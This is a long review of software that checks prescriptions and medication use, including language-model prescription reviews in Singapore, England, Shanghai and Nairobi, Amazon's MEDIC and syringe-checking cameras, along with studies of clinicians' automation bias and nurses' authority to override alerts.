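Pharmacists see the alerts on a screen they use while reviewing orders, and they decide whether to contact the doctor. This makes a high alert rate more tolerable. Jeong and colleagues cite a study of a different system in which 20% of the raw alerts were right, compared with 71% of those left after a pharmacist had filtered them.

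To test the system, at least two pharmacists read every anticoagulant prescription on the chosen days, including those without an alert. This let the researchers look for errors the system had missed, which the Sheba trial had not allowed.

| | Hospital A, 2 days | Hospital B, 5 days | Hospital C, 5 days | Hospital C, 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 466 | 966 | 417 | 31 |
| With an alert | 88 (19%) | 310 (32%) | 117 (28%) | 7 (23%) |
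| Needing a pharmacist's intervention | 12 | 82 | 22 | 4 |
| Missed by the software | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alerts that were right | 14% | 26% | 19% | 57% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The software flagged all 120 prescriptions that needed an intervention, but it also raised roughly three unnecessary alerts for each correct one. Perfect sensitivity is promising but uncertain when it is measured over only a few days. Hospital A had only 12 errors, so the true sensitivity there could be as low as 74%. The reviewers may also have looked harder for problems in the flagged orders, if they could see which ones those were.

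Moving the system between hospitals caused some problems. The learned model contributed to 39% of alerts at Hospital B but only 9% in the first test at Hospital C, probably because more laboratory results were missing at Hospital B. A missing result can be a valid reason for an alert, since patients on these drugs need regular blood tests, but the pharmacist must be able to tell a missing result from an abnormal one.

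The system probably also fails to solve the problem of doses that are commonly too low. The published list of alert types includes overdosing but not underdosing. The learned model can't be relied on to catch them either, because it was trained on the interventions of one hospital's pharmacists. If they usually let low doses pass, the model will have learned to do the same.

### No trial has shown fewer injuries

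No randomised trial has shown that an outlier detector, MedGuard or the Seoul system reduces injuries from drugs. None of the 22 studies that Hêche and colleagues reviewed was a randomised trial, and Jeong and colleagues did not measure bleeding, clots or deaths.

The evidence for electronic tools in general is somewhat better. Colin, Octaviany and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions*, found 12 trials of tools such as insulin calculators, prescribing alerts and barcode scanning. After removing three trials with outlying results, they estimated that the tools reduced the risk of medication errors by 15%. Only two of the remaining trials measured adverse drug events. Their combined results suggested a 23% reduction, but the confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to a 10% increase. None of the 12 trials tested software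 that looks for unusual prescriptions.

A trial now under way may show whether a machine-learning model can prevent drug injuries by predicting which patients are at risk. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to randomise primary care practices to receive prompts about patients at high risk of an opioid overdose. The model does not look for mistaken orders, so even a clear success would provide little evidence about MedAware or MedGuard.

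A direct test would have to be large, because most errors harm nobody and the software catches only some of them. If 5% of hospital patients were injured by a drug and the alerts lowered this to 4.5%, a trial would need about 57,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised whole wards. The CONCERN trial included nearly 61,000 admissions, so a trial on that scale is feasible.

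## Language models that check prescriptions, and a camera that checks syringes

Fixed rules and outlier detectors compare structured entries, such as a drug code, a dose and a diagnosis. But much of what a pharmacist needs to know is in sentences that clinicians type. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can process those sentences. Developers train it on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, and it can then write answers to questions. Researchers have tried using such models to check prescriptions, both on invented cases and in working clinics.

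### How a language model reviews a prescription

Suppose the pneumonia patient is on her third day of gentamicin. A review might work like this:

1. The software gathers her diagnoses, drugs, test results and notes and arranges them as text in date order. One of the notes mentions that she wears a hearing aid.
2. It looks up gentamicin in a drug reference and copies out the passages on dose, kidney function and hearing.
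3. It gives the model the record, the passages and written instructions, such as to list every drug problem with the evidence for it and to propose an action.
4. The model writes that her kidney function has fallen since Monday and that she already has hearing loss, both of which make gentamicin riskier. It suggests measuring the level of the drug in her blood before the next dose and considering another antibiotic.
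5. A pharmacist compares this with the record and decides whether to call the doctor.

A fixed rule could catch the kidney result, but few hospitals would have a rule for a hearing aid in a nurse's note.

The second step is called retrieval. One method converts every passage of the reference into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A simpler method uses the drug's code to find its entry. Some systems skip retrieval and rely on what the model learned in training. This is riskier because the model produces likely text without checking it, and can state a false dose as fluently as a true one. Researchers call these invented facts hallucinations.

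### Pharmacists with and without the model in Singapore

For *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 fictional cases containing 91 prescribing errors, adapted from errors that pharmacists had recorded at their hospital. Five language models first reviewed the cases alone. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the most errors (51%), and Google's Gemini Flash found the fewest (16%). Retrieval from the hospital's drug guides improved every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found 49% with it, so the researchers used that model without retrieval.

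Six pharmacists then reviewed one set of seven or eight cases alone and another set with the model's notes attached. They had 90 minutes for each set. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the problem, proposed an acceptable remedy and posed no significant risk to the patient.

| Errors found | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 91 | 46% | 51% | 61% |
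| The 29 that could cause serious harm | about 44% | 52% | 66% |

The 44% is calculated from the published statement that pharmacists were 1.5 times as accurate on serious errors with the model's help. If each serious error came up once under each arrangement, pharmacists found about 19 with the model and 13 without it. The result is promising, but the study was small, and the differences in overall accuracy between the three arrangements could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Even with the model, pharmacists missed a third of the serious errors, and 43% of the problems they reported were not on the expert panel's list.

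The pharmacists found a smaller share of wrong doses with the model (43%) than without it (52%). Ong and colleagues point out that the model was not trained only on current dosing guidelines, and that doses vary between countries. Its wrong advice may have led some pharmacists to abandon a correct answer, which would be automation bias.

### Real records from the NHS

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b on the records of real patients, which are messier than invented cases. OpenAI released this model in August 2025 for anyone to download and run. The researchers selected 300 patients, many with complicated illnesses or risky prescriptions, from the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. They excluded 23 because of poor data. The model had no drug reference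 to consult, and an experienced clinician judged its answers for the other 277 patients.

| | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients with a problem** | **206** | |
| Model flagged a problem | 206 | 100% |
| It also named every issue correctly | 121 | 59% |
| It also proposed the right remedy | 71 | 34% |
| **Patients without a problem** | **71** | |
| Model flagged nothing | 59 | 83% |

The model had a sensitivity of 100% (95% confidence interval 98.2% to 100%) and a specificity of 83.1% (72.7% to 90.1%). It gave a completely correct answer for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). The 277 included 59 patients who needed nothing, and among the rest, the model gave a completely correct answer for only about one in three.

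The perfect sensitivity is probably an overestimate. Only one clinician did the grading, while looking at the model's answers, and may have overlooked problems that the model had also missed. The model also gave inconsistent answers when the researchers ran it ten times on the same records, and patients it had initially cleared stayed clear only 63% of the time. The researchers calculated that the model's repeat answers would match its first ones in about 88% of patients, yet the clinician had agreed with the first ones in 96%. They concluded that seeing the answers first had influenced the clinician.

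Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures, in 148 patients, into five types:

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting before finding out more | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because it interacts with a painkiller, without asking the specialist |
| Following a guideline that doesn't suit the patient | 49 | Restarting four kinds of heart drug in a frail woman of 80 who had stopped them nine months earlier |
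| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of the same tablet as a duplicate |
| Getting facts wrong | 25 | Implying that a drug for angina was an opioid |
| Choosing the right goal but unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive pill before discussing a replacement |

The duplicate tablets belonged to a 56-year-old woman who took 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg of ramipril, a blood pressure drug. Her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The model recommended stopping the smaller tablet, which would have cut her dose by a third, even though the researchers had written in its instructions that doctors commonly combine prescriptions to reach a dose.

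In other cases the instructions may have caused the failure. They required specific actions and allowed referral to a specialist only if the model also stated what needed to happen. The clinician then marked the model down for not seeking specialist advice about methotrexate. The researchers acknowledge that requiring decisive answers may have encouraged overconfidence. The records also contained no typed notes, so they often didn't show what a frail patient wanted from treatment.

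The researchers judged how much harm each failure would have caused if someone had followed the advice without checking it: none for 48%, mild for 44% and moderate for 7.5%. One failure could have caused severe harm, because the model recommended immediately stopping verapamil, which the patient needed to control their heart rate.

### Seventy-seven warnings in Shanghai

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested how well pharmacists handle a model's warnings. They used 213 past outpatient prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital, 62 of which senior pharmacists judged inappropriate. Two junior pharmacists then reviewed each prescription in a crossover design, one unaided and the other with warnings from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small Alibaba model that ran on the hospital's own server.

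The pharmacists caught 34 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions (55%) without the model and 61 (98%) with it. The model warned about 77 prescriptions, and the pharmacists could accept or override each warning.

| | Prescription was inappropriate | Prescription was appropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning accepted | 61 | 5 | 66 |
| Warning overridden | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| **Total** | **62** | **15** | **77** |

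The pharmacists rejected two-thirds of the model's false alarms, wrongly accepting the other five, and wrongly overrode only one real warning, which is a good trade. Together, the pharmacists and the model were right about 207 prescriptions, compared with 198 for the model alone and 176 for the pharmacists alone.

With the model's help, the pharmacists made only the six errors in the table, because the model had flagged every inappropriate prescription. They also took an average of 1.1 minutes per prescription instead of 2.3. If they skimmed the prescriptions without warnings, the danger could not show up in this sample. For this reason, Liu, Ding and colleagues recommend regular audits of unflagged prescriptions.

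The test was also fairly easy in some ways. Both pharmacists had only one or two years' experience, and a senior pharmacist would probably gain less. Most of the problems were drugs that did not match the recorded diagnosis. As with MedGuard, some of those drugs may have been right and the diagnosis not recorded. None of the problems was a dangerous interaction or a confirmed contraindication (a reason a patient must not have a drug). The software had no access to kidney test results or allergies, so it would have missed the pneumonia patient's problem with gentamicin.

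The model's positive predictive value was 81% in this sample, where 29% of the prescriptions were inappropriate. The researchers calculate that it would fall to 35% in a clinic where 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate.

### How often the model invents facts

The Shanghai researchers also measured how much a drug reference reduces invented facts. They ran Qwen3-14B on all 213 prescriptions twice, once relying on its training alone and once with extracts from each drug's official leaflet. The software used drug codes to find the leaflets, and if it could not match a drug, it referred that drug to a pharmacist.

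Without the leaflets, the model made false statements about 42 prescriptions (19.7%). Nineteen were wrong advice about doses, 16 were claims of interactions that the leaflets did not support, and seven were false claims about what a drug is for. With the leaflets, the model made false statements about 10 prescriptions (4.7%). Eight of these concerned interactions, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs, where the model had to combine several leaflets.

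That is a large improvement, although the test favoured the run with the leaflets. The researchers counted a statement as an invented fact if it contradicted the leaflet or established guidance, so in the second run the model had much of the material used to judge its answers. They also checked only the problems the model raised, not its reasons for approving a prescription.

Retrieval did not help Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Singapore study, but the two results do not necessarily conflict. Ong and colleagues measured how many prescribing errors each model found, whereas this result concerns how many false statements a model made. Qwen3-14B is also a small model, so it may have had more to gain from a reference.

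In the NHS study, where the model had no reference to consult, only 14% of failures were errors of fact. In five of those, the model made up what a medicine contained. It made three different mistakes about Monomil XL, a brand of angina drug, and in one case implied that the drug contained clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots. A lookup in a drug database should prevent such mistakes, but it would not reveal that a frail patient had good reasons to stop her tablets. Normand and colleagues therefore doubt that better references alone will make these systems safe.

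### AI Consult: interruptions in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients. In 2024 Penda gave them a language model that commented on a visit when they clicked a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits. The next version, AI Consult, runs automatically. Each time the clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the drugs, the software sends the text so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of relevant guidelines.

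A green tick means the model has found no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red marks a serious concern and interrupts the visit with a message the clinician has to acknowledge. The clinician can then change the decision or keep it.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a yellow alert about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The alert flagged his fast heart rate, and the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, listened to his chest and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said that without the alert, she would have sent him home.

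*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians at each clinic. Physicians then graded a sample of 5,666 records without knowing which group each visit belonged to. The error rates in this table are calculated from the published reductions.

| Visits with an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction | Reduction in the first month |
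|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The first three columns of figures cover the main study period, which began after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool. In that first month, the reductions for diagnosis and treatment were small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left almost as many red warnings unresolved as those without it, for whom the software recorded warnings but didn't show them. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and told each clinician with AI Consult how they ranked on unresolved warnings. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in this group, compared with 40% in the other. Only clinicians with the tool got the coaching and rankings, so the study measured their effect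 together with that of the software.

The physicians also graded the clinicians' notes rather than the care itself, so a tool that prompts fuller notes can improve the grade without changing the care. They found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended on red, 54% on yellow and 34% on green. Errors were therefore less common in visits that ended on green, but a green tick did not guarantee good treatment.

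Red warnings were common, although Penda reserved them for serious concerns. At the start of the study, at least one part of the record was marked red on its first check in 45% of visits with the tool. By the end, this had fallen to 35%. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes, but clinicians may also have learned what to write to keep the warning from appearing. OpenAI funded the study and employs some of the researchers.

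### A randomised trial with patients' outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial at 16 Penda clinics that tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used AI Consult. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. An expert panel decided which patients had a treatment failure, including death or unresolved symptoms, within 14 days.

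Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). NPR calls this a "23% decrease in treatment failures", although the group with the tool had slightly more failures. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics with more AI patients, the unadjusted comparison would make the tool look less effective than it was.

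The trial did not show a benefit, but it also did not rule out a useful one. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works for PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people because treatment failures are so rare in primary care.

Rare outcomes can't fully explain the trial's results. The tool improved the experts' ratings of diagnoses and treatment plans, as in the earlier study, but the trial found no difference in prescribing. Among feverish patients, 42% received the correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, including those who correctly received no antibiotics. The number of patients was small, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that records with higher ratings mean better prescriptions.

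Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's decision about the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. Much of the software's good advice therefore had no chance to help the patient.

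The tool seems to have been safe. The group with the tool had 14 deaths or hospital admissions and the other group had 17, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. It cost about four US cents per patient.

### What newer models change

None of these studies tested a leading model of late 2026. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024. The NHS and Shanghai researchers used models they could run inside a secure network, to keep patients' records private. Liu, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was less capable than the leading commercial ones. The error rates in these studies are therefore weak evidence of how well the best language models now perform.

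Language models have improved quickly from one generation to the next. Normand and colleagues cite a test of 5,000 realistic health conversations, on which OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, scored 60% and GPT-4o scored 32%. In their own tests, gpt-oss-120b did much better than a smaller model from the same family, and better than a 27-billion-parameter model that Google had adapted for medicine. But setting gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer lowered its score slightly, because the model then raised more false alarms.

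In a more recent test, run in April 2026, Huang, Sun and Liu gave five models 100 prescriptions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists (*Performance of large language models in prescription review*, 2026). The prescriptions contained 270 known problems.

| Model | Problems found |
|---|---|
| Kimi (kimi-k2) | 70% |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 65% |
| Qwen (qwen3.5-plus) | 57% |
| Doubao (doubao-seed-2-0-pro) | 52% |
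| ChatGPT (gpt-4o-mini) | 45% |

ChatGPT's last place means little, because the model tested was gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The test's main score also didn't count false alarms, so a model that flagged everything could have scored well.

A stronger model should make fewer mistakes about facts, and probably fewer about when a guideline does not apply. Penda designed AI Consult to make switching models easy. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because slower models would answer after the clinician had moved on. Speed matters less for a pharmacist who reviews prescriptions in a batch.

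Even a better model can't use a conversation that nobody recorded, and a hospital still has to choose how many false alarms to tolerate. In Nairobi, clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, although experts approved of most of them. A more accurate model could improve care there only to a limited extent unless clinicians also acted on more of its advice.

### MEDIC: the instructions on the label

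A language model can also help after the doctor has chosen the drug. At Amazon Pharmacy, an American online pharmacy, technicians turn doctors' instructions into directions that patients can follow. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of methotrexate, where the patient could die if the doctor writes "once weekly" and the technician types "once daily". A pharmacist checks the typed directions and sends back any that are wrong, and the pharmacy counts each correction as a near miss.

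Amazon's software, MEDIC (medication direction copilot), suggests the directions to the technician. It uses DistilBERT, a small early language model that the researchers trained further on 1,000 directions labelled by experts and on artificial variations of them. DistilBERT picks out the parts of the doctor's text, such as the dose, the route and how often to take the drug, and conventional software assembles them into a sentence. If a part is missing or conflicts with a drug database, MEDIC makes no suggestion and the technician types the directions unaided. This design prevents MEDIC from inventing details, as other language models are prone to do.

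When Amazon put MEDIC into use, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) compared with the pharmacy's previous software. In the paper's separate test on 1,200 old prescriptions, a version of Google's T5 trained on 1.5 million directions could have caused 1.51 times as many near misses as MEDIC, and Anthropic's Claude, given ten examples, could have caused 4.38 times as many. One of Claude's errors added an extra dose of insulin at bedtime, which could kill a patient.

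MEDIC did better than T5 overall only because it sometimes made no suggestion. On the roughly 80% of prescriptions for which MEDIC did make one, T5 would have caused 42% fewer near misses. On the rest, T5 still produced directions, with misleadingly high confidence scores, and made enough mistakes to outweigh that advantage. A tool that leaves hard cases to a person can therefore be safer for a pharmacy than one that is usually more accurate.

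The 33% fall in near misses is less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests, because it comes from a before-and-after comparison. A near miss also counts only if the pharmacist notices the error, so if fluent suggestions made pharmacists less watchful, near misses would fall while more errors reached patients. Pais and colleagues had no reports from patients that could rule this out, although better directions are the more likely explanation for a fall this large.

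### A camera that compares the vial with the syringe

None of these tools can check an injection as someone prepares it. In an operating theatre, an anaesthetist often chooses a drug, draws it up and injects it without anyone else checking. Suppose the pneumonia patient needs surgery to drain infected fluid from around her lung. The anaesthetist has labelled a syringe for an anti-nausea drug, but picks up a similar-looking vial of a drug that raises blood pressure.

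A camera worn on the anaesthetist's head can catch this kind of swap. Software finds the vial and the syringe in the picture, identifies the drug on each label, and sounds an alarm if the two do not match. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that such a system detected swaps with 99.6% sensitivity and 98.8% specificity.

Those figures are excellent, but swaps are rare. If one syringe in 1,000 contained the wrong drug, a specificity of 98.8% would mean about 12 false alarms for every real one. That might be tolerable if the anaesthetist can dismiss each alarm by glancing at the label. The camera also checks only that the labels agree, so it would raise no alarm if the anaesthetist had chosen the wrong drug and labelled the syringe to match, or had drawn up ten times the right dose.

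Researchers in Uganda have built a much cheaper version for hospitals that can't afford barcode scanning. *Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection* (Nsumba, Kaitesi and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that weighs 145 grams, costs about $100 in parts and needs no internet connection. It uses YOLOv11n, a small model that recognises objects in images, and sounds its alarm through a buzzer. Clinicians wore it during eight surgical sessions and found it comfortable. The pilot tested the hardware but did not measure how many swaps the device would catch or how often its alarm would be false.

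## When the clinician and the alert disagree

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was caring for a patient with leukaemia when he triggered a sepsis alert. She was sure the alert was wrong, because leukaemia can make blood counts abnormal without any infection and she believed the software didn't account for this. She still drew the blood that the hospital's protocol called for, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, recounts the case from a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report.

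Beebe said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol after a sepsis alert. She said she would have needed a doctor's approval to override it, and could have been disciplined if she was wrong. The medical centre disputed this, saying it recommends blood tests after an alert but does not require them. It said a nurse who strongly disagrees should use her clinical judgement and contact the doctor, and that it doesn't discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care".

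The protocol may have been reasonable even though the test was negative. Beebe told the nurses' union National Nurses United (2024) that her hospital's sepsis alerts come from its Epic record system. At Michigan, only 12% of alerts from Epic's first sepsis model were right, so most tests prompted by such alerts would be negative even if the protocol were worth having. We also know about this case partly because the nurse was right, since a nurse who had wrongly dismissed an alert would be less likely to tell a newspaper.

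### Who decides, and what happens in the meantime

The medical centre said that its doctors and nurses have "ultimate decision-making authority". Hospitals often make similar statements, and some laws require human oversight of such software, but neither the statements nor the laws specify what a nurse can do when an alert appears. Her authority depends on several practical arrangements, which the two sides described differently.

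| | Beebe's account | The hospital's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who may dismiss the alert | A doctor | Doctors and nurses |
| What a nurse needs in order to dismiss it | A doctor's approval | Her own judgement, and contact with the doctor |
| What happens by default | The nurse draws blood | The protocol recommends a blood test |
| Whether an override can count against her | Yes, if she is wrong | Only if it blatantly breaches standards of care |
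| Whether she can weigh the alert properly | She could not find out why it appeared | No answer reported |

In all the accounts, a nurse who disagrees with the alert has to contact a doctor. The important question is whether she must draw blood before the doctor answers. If she must, her judgement has no effect whenever the doctor is busy, but if she may wait, care for a patient who does have sepsis could be delayed by an hour.

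The hospital's records could settle part of the dispute by showing how often nurses dismissed sepsis alerts and how long doctors took to reply. A lack of disciplinary cases would prove less, because nurses who believe they will be punished tend to comply, giving the hospital no reason to discipline them.

A default also matters more when the step it triggers is risky. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter, which meant that her kidneys might not cope with the fluid and it could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without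 adding fluid.

This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. Nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed the patient. The software raised the alert but did not order the fluids. A protocol called for them in response to the alert, and a more senior nurse insisted on giving them. Hart could override the software only by defying that nurse, and the disagreement ended because a doctor happened to overhear it.

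### How often wrong advice changes a clinician's mind

Beebe and Hart both recognised what they thought was a bad alert, but experiments suggest that clinicians often fail to recognise bad advice from AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) as evidence of overreliance. The researchers gave 457 American clinicians short written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. Without help, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. When they saw predictions from a model with a deliberate bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Half of the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the model had supposedly relied on, which should have exposed the bias, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

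*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much larger effect in a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues from the same year. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious each image looked after seeing a rating they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
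|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The danger is probably smaller in practice, because users would soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

People also defer to bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered clinicians' accuracy whichever label it had. So some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general readiness to trust advice, which would remain if a hospital switched off the software.

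The damage also depends on how often the software is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93. They had also been wrong without the model in 81 of those 93, so only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong, about one in 440.

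That is reassuring about this model, but less so about the pathologists' independence. On their own, they were right in at most 39 of the 120 cases: the 12 in which they changed to a wrong answer and the 27 in which they did not give the model's answer. So they gave up at least 31% (12 of the 39) of the correct diagnoses that the model contradicted. They made few mistakes mainly because the model was rarely wrong.

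### Language models and their citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate with a language model. The study asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw an answer from a system built on Meta's Llama-4 Scout, along with extracts from the sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported the system's answer and could then change their own answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

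The physician was wrong and the software right in 171 decisions, and the physician was right and the software wrong in 48. This table shows what the physicians did, depending on whether they thought at least one source supported the software's answer.

| | A source seemed to support it | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, software right: physician corrected the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
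| Physician right, software wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where the software wrongly contradicted them. Citations are supposed to help clinicians catch wrong answers, but nearly all of these reversals came when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer. That does not prove that the citations caused the reversals, because the numbers are small and nobody randomised which answers had convincing sources. Some questions may have been confusing enough to cause errors in the software's answer, its sources and the physician's final answer.

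The software helped on average because it had far more chances to correct a physician than to mislead one. At these rates, the gain would disappear if the software had about 1.8 chances to mislead for each chance to correct. A sepsis alert as inaccurate as the one at Michigan would easily exceed that ratio. But counting mistakes isn't enough to judge such an alert, because an unnecessary blood test does much less harm than an untreated infection.

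Clinicians can ignore good advice and accept bad advice from the same tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 visits to 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. Reviewers judged that the model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The model made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. Some may have matched what the clinician had already written, so the software did not necessarily introduce all 67. In 118 visits, clinicians using the tool completely removed a risk from their original notes.

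### Doctors who stop looking

Clinicians who stop using a tool avoid its errors but also lose its benefits. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week pilot, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a system built on several language models that advises doctors in an Israeli emergency department. The pilot followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the tool. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events, but doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30%. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

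Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28%. If doctors used it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, they would use it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline in use to exhaustion. That may explain the decline within a shift, although doctors may also have had more patients waiting by then. Exhaustion explains the decline over four weeks less well, since doctors had no obvious reason to be more tired at the start of a shift in the fourth week than in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned when the tool was worth opening. The odds of using it were about three times as high when radiology was involved, which suggests that they were choosing when to use it. Even an appropriate answer may not have been useful if the doctor already knew it.

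Use of hospital AI tools does not always drop sharply. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that attracted 1,028 users over five months, more than half of whom used it at least weekly. They held 14,910 conversations, or about one per user every ten days. But they mostly asked it to find information and draft notes, and people may keep using a tool that saves them work longer than one that checks their decisions.

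### The nurses' objection and the hospitals' defence

SHAKED's users could ignore it without consequence, whereas many nurses say they cannot ignore an alert. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute that draws on focus groups with nurses, argues that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible if the software makes a mistake. The report looks most closely at three tools, for staff scheduling, patient monitoring and record-keeping, so it is stronger evidence about nursing work than about sepsis or drug alerts.

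In a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 nurses, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of these roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the software, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31%, or about 7% of the whole sample, were not allowed to override it. A union's survey may attract nurses with complaints, and the question covered more than clinical alerts, but the answers suggest that Beebe's experience was not unique.

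Another complaint is that false alerts take time to follow up. E.C. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told National Nurses United that he could spend nearly an hour on them. He has to call the patient's doctor, and both of them write a report. He told Scientific American that he estimates about half of the alerts are false, but hospital policy requires staff to assess every one. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians and that decisions remain with care teams.

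Both can be true, because staff may be free to decide on the treatment but not to skip the assessment. If half of the alerts are right, Kaiser's program is far more accurate than most of the sepsis and deterioration tools that researchers have tested. The study of 19 Kaiser hospitals also found fewer deaths with it. Mitchell's hour is a real burden, but it may be part of why the program worked.

Hospitals argue for mandatory steps mainly because clinicians may not act on a correct alert. Paging a charge nurse did not help patients in the 2011 St. Louis trial, and clinicians in Nairobi often failed to act on good advice. A tired nurse can dismiss a correct alert as easily as a wrong one, and delay is dangerous in sepsis. A protocol also spares a junior nurse from having to persuade a sceptical doctor that a test is needed.

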